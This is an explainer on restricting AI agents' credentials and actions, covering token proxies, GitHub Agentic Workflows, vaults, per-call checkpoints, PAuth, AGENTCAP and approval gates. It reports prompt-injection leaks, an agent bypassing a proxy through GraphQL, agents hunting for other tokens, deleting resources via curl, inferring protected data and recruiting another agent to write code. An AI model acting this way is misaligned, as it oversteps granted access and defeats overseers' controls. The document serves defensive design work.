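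Some programs won't run without a token. For these, a deployer can supply a fake token and route all of the agent's web traffic through a proxy, a program that swaps in the real token on approved requests. Haulos, in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, uses these "surrogate" credentials in Airut, a system for giving Claude Code tasks by email or Slack. Anyone who copies a surrogate can't use it anywhere else.

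### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in the GitLost test, keeps tokens from the agent and also separates reading from writing:

```
During the run:   GitHub → gateway → agent
After the run:    agent's buffered writes → checks → write job → GitHub
```

The agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment with a limited view of the machine. Three trusted containers run alongside it: a firewall that lets the agent reach only approved internet domains, an API proxy that adds the key for the model provider, and a gateway that handles connections to MCP servers. The gateway starts each local MCP server in a separate container and is the only component with access to the servers' credentials. According to GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, the gateway receives secrets through environment variables in its own container, not the agent's.

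The agent can read from GitHub through a read-only MCP server. To request a change, it calls a tool such as `create_issue`, which records the request without changing anything on GitHub. The workflow processes these requests after the agent finishes.

The deployer lists the kinds of write operation that the agent may request, and each kind has a maximum. The defaults in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* include one new issue, one comment and one pull request per run. If the deployer of a labelling agent permits only `add-labels`, the agent cannot close an issue. If the deployer also permits closing issues, a confused agent could close only one per run by default.

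A second AI agent then checks the output for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes this agent as using the same AI engine as the workflow but running in a separate job without write permissions. It receives the buffered output and the workflow's original prompt, and it must return a "safe" verdict before any write goes ahead. This check is less dependable than the numerical limits because it relies on a model's judgement, and an attacker may be able to word the output so that it looks harmless.

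Finally, a separate job cleans the text and carries out the permitted writes. It has only the permissions those writes need, such as write access to issues for posting a comment. GitHub uses the same arrangement for the task-tracking services Jira and Linear, so the agent never receives their credentials either.

Each trusted component also keeps a log. The firewall records which sites the agent contacted, the API proxy records the agent's exchanges with the model, and the gateway records its tool calls. These logs let an investigator reconstruct much more of a run than GitHub's record of the final write shows.

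Buffering has disadvantages. The agent can't see the result of a write while it is still working, so it has to use a temporary identifier to refer to an issue it has just proposed. If a write fails, any writes that depend on it don't run, but the workflow doesn't reverse writes that have already succeeded.

Even if a workflow lists no permitted writes, GitHub lets it create one issue by default unless the deployer turns this off. Some configured outputs publish text or merge pull requests without a person reviewing them first.

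### What a permitted read and a permitted comment can leak

This design stops several of the attacks and accidents described earlier. An injected agent can't copy a GitHub token that is outside its container or upload files to a website that the firewall blocks. It also can't force-push to a branch or delete one, because its GitHub connection is read-only and the writes it can request include neither action.

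It did not stop GitLost, because the workflow permitted both the read and the comment, and the comment contained ordinary private text rather than a secret that a filter could recognise.

To block such a leak reliably, the checkpoint has to remember what the agent has read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains how a method called decentralised information flow control would do this. Every source, destination and agent has a secrecy label, which is a set of tags such as "private repository A". Two rules compare the labels:

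**read allowed only if secrecy(source) ⊆ secrecy(agent)**

**write allowed only if secrecy(agent) ⊆ secrecy(destination)**

In the GitLost case, the agent needs the private repository's tag before it can read the README. A public issue doesn't have that tag, so the second rule forbids the comment, however the attacker phrases the request. The same rule would block a harmless public reply from that agent. A deployer who wants public replies would have to deny the agent access to private repositories.

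When GitHub Next described the method, Agentic Workflows tracked data from private repositories but did not yet stop it from reaching public places. The code change GitHub merged in July suggests it has since started blocking that data.

The filter that hides strangers' content already enforced matching trust rules. If the deployer has enabled approvals, a maintainer can let a single issue through by adding an approval label or an emoji reaction. This helps an agent that must read public bug reports, although a maintainer could still approve an issue without noticing an instruction planted in it.

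### A test of credential custody

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested whether an agent's code could use a credential without being able to see it. They used the company's own system, Corvic Security Vault. The code names a "connector", such as one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests to that connector's address.

The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 and set the expected outcomes of their 16 checks in advance. In the GitHub experiment, code without a token asked GitHub which user it was signed in as, and GitHub returned an identity. The request had no authorisation header when the code prepared it, so the vault must have added the credential afterwards. They also searched the sandbox's 20 environment variables, the process's environment file and 12 common credential locations, and found no secrets.

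Other checks tested whether credentials were sent to the wrong place. Three "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential. OpenAI's API rejected a request as unauthenticated even while the GitHub connector was attached. The successful GitHub call matters because a vault that never attached any credential would also have passed these checks.

All 16 checks had the expected outcome, but the connector in the other experiment didn't work. It was set to send the key in a header, but FRED, a source of economic data, requires the key in the web address and rejected the request. No credential leaked, but a vault can evidently store a key safely and still use it incorrectly.

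The experiments are good evidence that the vault kept this credential out of the places the researchers checked. They are much weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker, because nobody attacked the vault or ran a prompt-injection test against an agent using it. The researchers did not test redirects, OAuth token renewal, MCP sessions or a compromised destination, nor did they verify how the vault encrypts tokens or isolates customers from one another. They reported no figures for the delay it adds.

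Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but the difference makes sense because a vault attaches the same token, with the same permissions, to both harmful and useful requests.

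### A test of checking each call

Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda Data tested a checkpoint that judges the calls themselves. The company uses a fuller version in production, but the test used a simplified prototype and imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two services for managing tasks and support requests. The test covered 71 tasks, such as summarising issues without revealing certain fields, and four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

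The main comparison was between agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt and agents with the same rules plus the checkpoint. Across all the comparisons, the researchers ran 3,621 trials. The table includes agents that had neither protection:

| Outcome | No protection | Rules in the prompt | Rules and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
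| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent made a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent completed allowed work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made the agents' answers reveal less protected data, but the models still received almost as much of it. An answer can therefore look safe even though the agent has read protected data or passed it to another tool.

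The fall from 57.6% to 0.2% is less surprising than it looks. In most of the failures, protected data reached the model, which the checkpoint is meant to prevent, and the researchers chose both the tasks and the policies. Some groups of similar tasks were also much larger than others. When the researchers gave each group equal weight, the failure rate fell by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9.

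The checkpoint also worked well in 20 of the tasks when another model played an attacker that could rephrase its request after each reply. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone and in 2 of 227 with the checkpoint. It did not know how the checkpoint worked, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

The drop in completed tasks is harder to interpret. The policies denied or held the requested action in 12 of the 71 tasks, and agents with the checkpoint fulfilled none of these. In the 54 tasks where the checkpoint narrowed the request or the reply, these agents fulfilled 71.7%. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to estimate how often such a checkpoint would obstruct ordinary work.

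With Claude Sonnet 4.6, simple controls on which records an agent could see prevented failures in only 46.7% of trials, because a permitted record could still contain a forbidden field. Removing whole fields raised this to 69.4%. Hiding certain values and restricting which fields the agent could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking passwords and similar patterns in free text raised it to 100%. Pattern matching can't catch every secret, so the 100% figure applies only to these tasks.

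The researchers tried having another model review the agent's messages instead. This left a failure rate of 58.6%, because the review came after the agent had read the data or made the change. It also required 930 more model calls, while the checkpoint needed no extra calls. The researchers did not measure how much time the checkpoint added to each request.

Even with the checkpoint, some agents worked out protected information. In four trials, the answer contained an email address that the model had never received. The agent had guessed it from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched a hidden email field for different words and reported how many records matched each one. The counts revealed part of the field's contents, even though the replies never showed an address.

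A fault in the imitation services affected 116 trials in the main comparison, but without those trials the reduction was still 40.5 points, compared with 41.2. It matters more to a deployer that the evaluation did not cover live services, MCP connections, limits that build up over several calls, or resuming a held request after someone approves it. The checkpoint also doesn't control messages between agents, so agent A could still ask agent B to write to a repository even if the checkpoint could block the write itself.

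### How the arrangement can still fail

A proxy that checks each request can still allow forbidden ones if its rules have gaps. Airut's proxy restricted the agent to certain repositories by checking the web address of each request. GitHub also has a GraphQL interface, which uses one address for all requests and puts the target in the request body. The proxy allowed all requests to that address because GitHub's command-line program depends on it. In a scheduled security test, Claude used this route to open an issue in a public repository that the rules were supposed to exclude.

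The token did not prevent this either, although it covered only two repositories. Haulos found that GitHub lets any signed-in user or app open issues in any public repository. A GitHub App token limited to a few private repositories may still let an agent publish their contents elsewhere. Airut now inspects the body of GraphQL requests and can block specific operations, such as creating issues.

In this case, the data left through GitHub itself, which the agent's firewall has to allow. Data can also leave through the model provider. Haulos describes how an injected agent could upload files to an attacker's account at Anthropic, whose servers Claude Code has to reach. Airut counters this by discarding any credential other than the one it expects. An agent that can push code may also be able to run it in GitHub Actions, outside its sandbox, with open internet access and the repository's secrets.

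Other credentials on the machine can defeat these protections. Coding agents need the compilers and other programs installed there, so GitHub Agentic Workflows shows the agent much of the file system and covers selected paths with empty folders. A credential outside those paths may stay visible. GitHub's documentation says this setup also gives the agent access to the home directory, where many programs save logins. A new virtual machine probably has few saved logins unless an earlier step added one, but a developer's laptop may have dozens. GitHub tells deployers to review custom steps separately.

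Keeping a key secret also doesn't stop the agent from using it. GitHub warns that its API proxy does not distinguish between the agent and other code in the agent's container. A malicious program there could probably send requests to the model through the proxy without having access to the key.

Finally, the component that holds the tokens becomes a valuable target. GitHub says that if an attacker breaks into its gateway or firewall, the protections built on top of them may fail. More detailed rules can increase this risk because, as Haulos points out, any code added to the checkpoint may contain a bug that an attacker can exploit.

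How much a break-in exposes depends on where the tokens are stored. GitHub's gateway runs on the same virtual machine as the workflow, so it needs only that workflow's tokens. A vault that serves a whole company, or many companies, may hold thousands. Kenney and colleagues cite the AI platform Hugging Face, which in June 2024 reported unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted apps and advised those affected to replace them. Narrow permissions and short expiry still matter for tokens in a central vault because they limit what an attacker can do with them.

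## Limiting permission to a single task

The checkpoint in the labelling example applied the same rules to every task, so it would have let the agent label issue 214 even if the developer had asked it to label a different issue. Several newer systems tie an agent's permissions to the request it is working on. Surapani and colleagues argue for this general approach, in which each action needs its own authorisation even if the agent received a broad credential at the start.

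### What scopes leave out

A scope authorises a kind of operation, with any details the account can use. Slack's `chat:write`, for example, lets an agent post messages, but a deployer can't use it to permit only one particular summary, posted once in one channel. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the kind of operation the "operator" and its details, such as the channel and the text, the "operands".

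Narrower scopes would not solve this, because a service would need a separate scope for every combination of channel and message, and some of the details don't exist yet when the user grants permission. If someone asks an agent to pay a quarter of their credit card balance, nobody knows the amount until the card company returns the balance. A spending limit doesn't help much, because a $500 limit lets an agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

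### How PAuth checks a call against the request

Sharma and colleagues built PAuth, a system in which each service uses the user's request to determine which calls to expect. Because the agent may be compromised, the services don't rely on its description of the task.

1. The user signs the text of the request, which prevents the agent from changing it. A program between the agent and the services sends the text to every connected service, along with descriptions of all the available tools.
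2. Each service has its own language model translate the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the program still breaks the restrictions after two retries, the service authorises no calls for that task.
3. Ordinary software extracts a "slice" from the program for each of the service's own tools. A slice describes the expected call, including how to compute each argument and which conditions must hold first. The service never runs the program itself.
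4. When a service returns a value to the agent, it adds an "envelope" containing the value, a formula that shows which call produced it, and the service's digital signature.
5. When the agent makes a call, the receiving service verifies the signatures on the attached envelopes, tests the conditions, computes each argument from the slice, and compares the results with what the agent sent. If they differ, the service asks the user.

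Only the second step uses a language model. That model doesn't receive web pages or issue comments, so instructions an attacker plants there can't reach it. It does receive other services' tool descriptions, which a malicious service might be able to exploit.

### Copying an issue title into Slack

Suppose GitHub and Slack both used PAuth, and a developer asked an agent to "post the title of issue 214 in acme/shop to #releases". Slack's slice might look like this:

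```
let issue = GitHub.getIssue("acme/shop", 214)
Slack.postMessage("#releases", issue.title)
```

The agent fetches the issue, and GitHub returns the title in an envelope, simplified here:

```
value:      "Login page crashes"
formula:    GitHub.getIssue("acme/shop", 214).title
signature:  (GitHub's)
```

The agent then sends Slack the channel, the text and the envelope. Slack verifies that GitHub signed the title and that the text matches it.

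| What the agent tries to post | With `chat:write` | With PAuth |
|---|---|---|
| The title of issue 214 in #releases | Slack accepts | Slack accepts |
| The same title in #general | Slack accepts | Slack asks the developer |
| The title of issue 215 in #releases | Slack accepts | Slack asks the developer |
| A private README in #releases | Slack accepts | Slack asks the developer |

A comment on the issue could still trick the agent into trying to post the README, but Slack would not post it without the developer's approval.

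The check has gaps. If a stranger put a harmful link in the title, Slack would post it, because the developer asked for the title, whatever it contained. If somebody corrected the title after GitHub signed it, the old title would still pass. The rules Sharma and colleagues describe also don't count calls, so the agent could perhaps post the title several times.

The example works because the agent only copies text. If the developer had asked for a summary of the issue, Slack could not have predicted the wording. PAuth represents such text with a placeholder that no value can match, so Slack would prompt the developer every time. PAuth would therefore be a poor fit for the agent that posts a summary every morning.

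### The AuthBench results

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, which they built from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. AuthBench has 100 tasks and 634 calls that no task authorises. Some of these calls change an argument, such as the recipient of a payment, while others use the wrong tool or skip a condition.

PAuth blocked all 634 calls, meaning that it prompted the user, who could still approve the call. As originally worded, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a prompt. The other 29 were vague or referred to information stored elsewhere. For example, one told the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" and to find the details in a Slack message. The researchers rewrote it to give her name, her email address and two channels. After such changes, PAuth accepted all 100 tasks, the figure in the paper's abstract.

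The researchers made the unauthorised calls directly, without waiting for an attack to fool a model. This is a good test of the final check, but it doesn't show how well the translation step would withstand an attack. Two of the researchers also inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors.

The translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for its own translation. The paper gives no figures for delay.

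### AGENTCAP: a token for each call

*AGENTCAP* runs between the agent and its MCP servers and applies a policy that the deployer writes in advance, so the service doesn't have to interpret the user's request. For each tool, the policy lists the permitted purposes, any calls the agent must make first, and the arguments that need protection. The agent states a purpose with each call. If the call passes, AGENTCAP issues a signed token for that action. In the banking example, the token lasts 30 seconds and works once.

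A manipulated agent can state a false purpose, so the check on arguments matters more. If the policy protects the recipient of a payment, AGENTCAP accepts a recipient that the user named but rejects one that appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read.

In the issue-title example, a deployer could protect the Slack channel this way but not the message, because a stranger may have written the title. The agent could still post the wrong text in #releases unless another rule prevented it. PAuth is more precise because it can require one particular piece of untrusted text.

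The researchers tested AGENTCAP on 949 AgentDojo attacks. It cut the share of successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Under attack, agents using AGENTCAP completed about as many of their users' tasks as they did without it. When there was no attack, AGENTCAP reduced task completion by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used arguments that the policy didn't protect, and others only needed the agent to give a misleading answer.

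These results depend on well-written policies. The researchers wrote theirs after reading the descriptions of the test tasks, but a deployer has to anticipate what users will ask. They also ran each test only once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

In Progent, the model writes the policy while the agent works. Progent stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP, but its agents completed 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% for AGENTCAP. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because the model's rules did not cover the arguments in those calls.

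*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested enforcement separately from the writing of permissions. The experiment submitted each request a model produced once with a broad token and again under three task-limited arrangements. With the broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the valid decisions under attack led to harm, depending on the model. None did under the task-limited arrangements. But the experiment supplied the correct permissions for each task in advance, so enforcing them was fairly easy. Progent's results suggest that working out the right permissions is harder.

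### Elastic least privilege: showing the agent what access costs

Parkinson and colleagues, who described the coding assistant with far more access than it needed, propose letting an agent's access grow and shrink during a task. Under "elastic least privilege", an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, within limits set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, and the agent can see the cost of each option while it plans:

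**cost per minute = s × sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions**

- **w** is the power of the permission: for example, 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
- **h** starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests.
- **s** rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. It is 1.5 when one of these is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses the third at any price.

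In the paper's example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It already reads public issues, which are untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 points a minute. Write access would also give it a way to send data out, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 points a minute. An agent that borrows both for 20 minutes at the start uses 240 points. If it instead reads for six minutes to find the fault and then borrows write access for another six, it uses 93, including a small surcharge for the repeated request.

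This is a proposal, and the figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate it. Nobody has shown that agents would choose the plan that uses less permission. *SudoBench* (2026) offers indirect evidence that models take visible permissions into account, though not reliably. Models refused 40% of unauthorised requests at first, and 86% when researchers told them where instructions came from and which scopes applied. This doesn't show that they would limit their use of permissions over a long task.

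Some of the protection would work even if the agent ignored the costs, because a separate program issues permissions and withdraws them when the time or budget runs out. In the simulation, an agent under attack got temporary access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out. It could not publish what it had read, because the system blocked it from reading private repositories and then publishing, even after withdrawing its access to them.

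### SkillScope: removing excess actions from skills

Agents can also exceed a task because of the instructions they load. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts, for a type of work. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for tracking periods of focused work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also tells the agent to collect the computer's command history and send data to an outside Telegram account.

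SkillScope looks for actions like these by generating realistic user requests and running each one twice in an isolated environment, once with the suspicious action and once without it. It treats the action as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the agent takes the action only when a request calls for it. Wu and colleagues found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or about 10%.

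In a test of 95 such skills, rewriting them reduced excessive actions from 472 to 54. The agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with 144 when the researchers deleted the actions instead. SkillScope appears to have used the same tasks to write the new conditions, so it may do less well on unfamiliar requests.

SkillScope doesn't change the agent's token. The model has to follow the new conditions, and Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes missed them among the skill's other instructions. SkillScope is useful for cleaning up skills before installing them, but it can't replace a check outside the model.

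### How the systems compare

The results below are not directly comparable. AuthBench sends unauthorised calls straight to the service, while an AgentDojo attack has to manipulate the model first, and many of the excessive actions in skills involve no attacker.

| System | Harmful or excessive actions stopped | Effect on legitimate work | Delay and cost | Change required of the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
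| PAuth | 634 of 634 calls | 29 of 100 tasks needed extra approval in their original wording | Delay not reported; up to about $0.04 per task for each service | Interpret requests and sign replies, unless the deployer runs a proxy |
| AGENTCAP | Attack success on AgentDojo fell to 5.1% and 0% | 3.1 and 7.2 points fewer tasks completed without an attack | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check | None, but the deployer writes a policy |
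| SkillScope | 418 of 472 excessive actions | All 249 tasks completed | About 47,000 tokens of model text per skill, before use | None |
| Elastic least privilege | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | None, but the deployer needs a program to issue and withdraw permissions |

AGENTCAP's approach is probably the most practical of these for a deployer using GitHub and Slack today. It checks calls outside the model, adds almost no delay, and works without the services' cooperation. Its main drawback is the work of writing and maintaining the policy.

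### Ambiguous, manipulated and changing tasks

Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguous language as a separate problem, noting that OAuth grants too much access even for a request as clear as "transfer exactly $100 to Bob". However, PAuth depends on clear requests far more than OAuth does.

Even a fairly clear request can leave details open. In one AuthBench task, a user asks the agent to refund 10.00 to an unnamed friend. PAuth handles this well by requiring the recipient to match the sender of a recent payment for that amount. But the bank's slice also sets the payment's subject to "Refund", which the user never specified. An agent that chose a different subject would apparently trigger a question to the user. For open-ended work, a fixed list of acceptable choices, like the labels in the checkpoint example, may work better than predicting one exact value.

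Manipulated requests are a more serious problem. PAuth's signature protects a request only after the user signs it, and the agent may help write the request before then. For example, if a request refers to an email address in a contacts file, the agent can look up the address, insert it into the request and highlight it for the user to confirm. If an attacker has changed the file, the user has to notice that the address is wrong.

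A multi-agent system may have no user to sign the request. In the three-agent company, for example, agent A turns Slack posts into tasks for agent B. If A could sign those tasks, PAuth would authorise whatever a stranger asked for in a post. Task permissions therefore need fixed limits that no request can override, such as the forbidden combinations in elastic least privilege.

Permissions for long tasks are difficult to set in advance because the agent often learns what it needs along the way. An agent asked to fix a failing build may not know at first which files to change. Sharma and colleagues suggest that agents plan further ahead and get approval for more steps at once, but an agent can't plan a repair before it finds the fault. Elastic least privilege suits this work better because the agent can borrow write access when it needs it. However, that access covers the whole repository,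 so the agent could still overwrite the wrong file.

### Whether existing standards can carry these permissions

OAuth already has an extension for more detailed permissions. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a field called `authorization_details`, which a program can use alongside scopes or instead of them. Their main example is a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant. A similar request for Slack might look like this, with a type and some fields invented for the example:

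```
{
  "type": "slack_message",
  "actions": ["post"],
  "identifier": "#releases",
  "text": "Login page crashes",
  "max_posts": 1
}
```

This describes the permission that `chat:write` can't express, but the agent has to know the title before requesting the token, and someone has to approve each new request. Sharma and colleagues object that for a task with many steps, this amounts to confirming every call. A service could in principle define a field that holds a formula or the user's whole request, but the standard doesn't specify how to check a call against either.

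The standard also leaves each service to define its own types, and a server must refuse any type it doesn't recognise. There is no common way to compare two detailed requests, so a general-purpose server couldn't automatically tell whether a sub-agent's permissions are narrower than its parent's. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft standard, would let programs look up how a service defines its types instead of relying on private agreements.

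It is unclear whether GitHub or Slack accepts these requests. A developer can check whether a service's published OAuth settings include `authorization_details_types_supported`, which lists the types the server accepts. Even if the field is present, the service would need suitable types for issues or messages.

For services that don't adopt PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest that a deployer could run a trusted proxy that holds the ordinary tokens. The proxy would check each call against the user's request and forward only those that match. GitHub and Slack would not have to change, but the proxy would carry the same risk as any other component that holds tokens.

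## Human approval, delay and undo for destructive actions

When a call doesn't match the user's request, PAuth prompts the user, who can still approve it. Many agent frameworks also use approval gates, which hold a proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. Gates matter most for destructive actions, which delete, overwrite or expose something and are hard or impossible to reverse. But people approve nearly everything a gate shows them, and for some actions a delay or a reliable way to undo the damage is better protection.

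### One approval, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches" in `acme/shop`, and the agent decides to delete the branch `checkout-v1`. The agent runs on Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and its deployer has marked the tool that deletes branches as needing approval. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* describes the process:

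1. The model proposes the call. Instead of running it, the framework ends the agent's run and returns an approval request.
2. The deployer's application takes the tool's name and arguments from the request and shows them to the developer: delete `checkout-v1` in `acme/shop`.
3. The developer approves or rejects the call.
4. The application passes the decision back in a new run of the same session, and the framework carries out the call only if the developer approved it.
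5. If the agent proposes another call that needs approval, the process starts again.

The framework leaves the second step to the deployer, who can easily get it wrong. Microsoft's C# sample prints only the tool's name, so a developer who sees `delete_branch` can't tell which branch will be deleted. The Python sample also prints the arguments.

The approval must also apply to that call alone. A developer's approval to delete `checkout-v1` must not let the agent delete `checkout-v2`. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record of the call, because the agent's description may be wrong. If the arguments change after the review, the software should check again.

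The branch can also change while the arguments stay the same. A colleague might push a week's work to `checkout-v1` while the request is waiting, and the developer's approval would then delete work that wasn't there when they looked. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this interval between check and action as a vulnerability in agents generally. The deployer could record the branch's latest commit with the approval and refuse the deletion if the branch no longer points to that commit.

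GitHub has a similar safeguard for pull requests. A setting described in *Available rules for rulesets* dismisses earlier approvals when new commits arrive. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains that without this setting, a developer can get approval for one version of the code and merge another.

The developer's original request is not an approval either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that tried to delete branches on the shared server after a user asked it to "clean up old branches". The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

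### Why the agent must not approve its own work

An approval gate needs a decision from someone other than the agent. On GitHub, a workflow could once supply the approval that a repository required, so a user could merge a change that no other person had reviewed. GitHub (2022) added a setting to block such approvals, but initially left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

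GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes how repository administrators can now choose which people, teams and apps may dismiss a review. They can use this to prevent an agent from dismissing a colleague's review.

These rules work only if GitHub can distinguish the agent from the developer. If an agent uses a developer's personal token, GitHub treats the agent's approval as the developer's own. The agent therefore needs a separate identity and must not have access to a token that can approve changes. Text that the agent reads can't count as approval, because an attacker could write "approved by the security team" in an issue comment.

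### Which actions need a gate

Microsoft suggests four criteria for deciding which tools need approval: whether they have side effects, whether they handle sensitive data, whether someone can reverse the result, and how much they affect at once. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to apply such criteria, in which software first refuses the most dangerous actions, then allows the low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person.

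The table applies the four criteria to an agent that does everyday work on one project. "Refuse" means that a person who wants the action has to do it without the agent.

| Action | Side effect | Sensitive data? | Reversible? | Breadth | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a label to an issue | Small change | No | Yes | One issue | Allow |
| Read private code | None | Yes | Not if the code leaks | One repository | Allow if the task needs it |
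| Comment on a public issue | Publishes text | Possibly | Not once someone reads it | Anyone online | Ask |
| Force-push to the main branch | Replaces history | Rarely | Usually | A whole branch | Refuse |
| Delete a repository | Removes code and issues | Possibly | Mostly, for 90 days | A whole repository | Refuse |
| Make a private repository public | Exposes code | Yes | Not once someone copies it | A whole repository | Refuse |
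| Post in a Slack channel for customers | Sends a message | Possibly | Not once someone reads it | Every member | Ask |
| Archive a Slack channel | Closes the channel | No | Yes | A whole channel | Allow, and tell the members |
| Delete a Slack channel | Removes every message | Possibly | No | A whole channel | Refuse |

In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers rated the risk of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A deployer who leaves approval decisions to whoever is on duty will therefore get inconsistent results, which is a good reason to write the rules down in advance.

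People can easily underestimate how much an agent can change by repeating a small action. According to Slack's API documentation, a workspace administrator's token can delete most messages in the workspace. Slack has no command for deleting messages in bulk, but an agent with that token could delete them one by one. An approval gate should therefore count calls, or show the whole batch before the first call runs.

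### Three different defaults

Microsoft's framework runs every tool without approval unless the deployer marks the tool as requiring it. If a deployer adds a tool for deleting repositories and forgets to mark it, an agent can call it without approval. The setting also applies to the whole tool. If one tool can run any terminal command, the deployer has to require approval for every command or for none, unless they write a finer check themselves.

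Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent, works freely on its own branch and submits the result as a draft pull request. GitHub says a person must review and merge it. The agent can push only to that branch, can't mark its draft as ready for review, and can't approve or merge any pull request. If the repository requires approvals, the person who asked for the work can't provide one, so someone else has to review it. By default, the repository's automated workflows don't run on the agent's code until somebody with write access clicks a button.

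GitHub says its general principle is to prevent its agents from making irreversible changes without a person involved. Pull requests work well for this with code, because changes are easy to discard before they are merged. Copilot Chat, another GitHub product, instead asks for approval before every MCP tool call, including harmless ones.

Claude Code used to request approval before running commands or changing files, but new sessions on several plans use "auto mode" by default from 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, rules allow routine actions such as reading files, and a classifier model reviews riskier ones. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

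### A gate in the framework or at the service

| | Gate in the framework | Gate at the service |
|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | Those the agent makes through the framework's tools | Every request of that kind, whatever program or token sends it |
| Information available | The user's request and the agent's earlier steps | The proposed change and the account behind it |
| Services covered | Any service the agent uses | One service, and only actions it has a rule for |
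| Way around it | Call the API directly with another token | Change the rule with an administrator's token |

A framework's approval gate on one tool does not stop an agent that finds a token and calls the API another way, as PocketOS's agent did with `curl`. A gate on a dedicated tool for deleting Railway volumes would not have triggered. A gate on all terminal commands would have shown the request to a reviewer, but among many routine ones. Anthropic's own incident log reports similar behaviour by an agent that, after an authentication error, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

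Removing a dangerous tool has the same weakness. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, recommends taking the delete action out of an agent's tool list if the main worry is a deleted database. He adds that an agent with a browser or command line might still use it to delete a production resource.

An approval step at the service can catch changes that arrive by a route nobody expected. Anthropic has an agent that helps engineers respond to outages. It can read logs and post in Slack, but it can't change code. In November 2025, after an upgrade to a newer model, it found the cause of an outage while no engineer was present and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. The second agent could write code, so the first agent's lack of write access didn't prevent the change. But the fix went into a pull request, and a person reviewed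 it before it reached production, because the review applied to the change itself, whichever agent had started it.

A deployer can therefore have GitHub require a pull request for code changes, and use a gate in the agent framework for actions that GitHub has no rule about. Slack's `chat:write` scope lets an agent post without anyone reviewing the text, so customer messages need a framework gate or a policy checkpoint that holds each message.

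### How often reviewers catch a dangerous action

Anthropic reported earlier that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most of the prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, which suggests they do object when a decision seems worth their attention.

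People who see many permission prompts stop reading them closely, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

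The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if users accept fewer interruptions. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and if these testers caught one in seven, ordinary users are unlikely to catch most of them.

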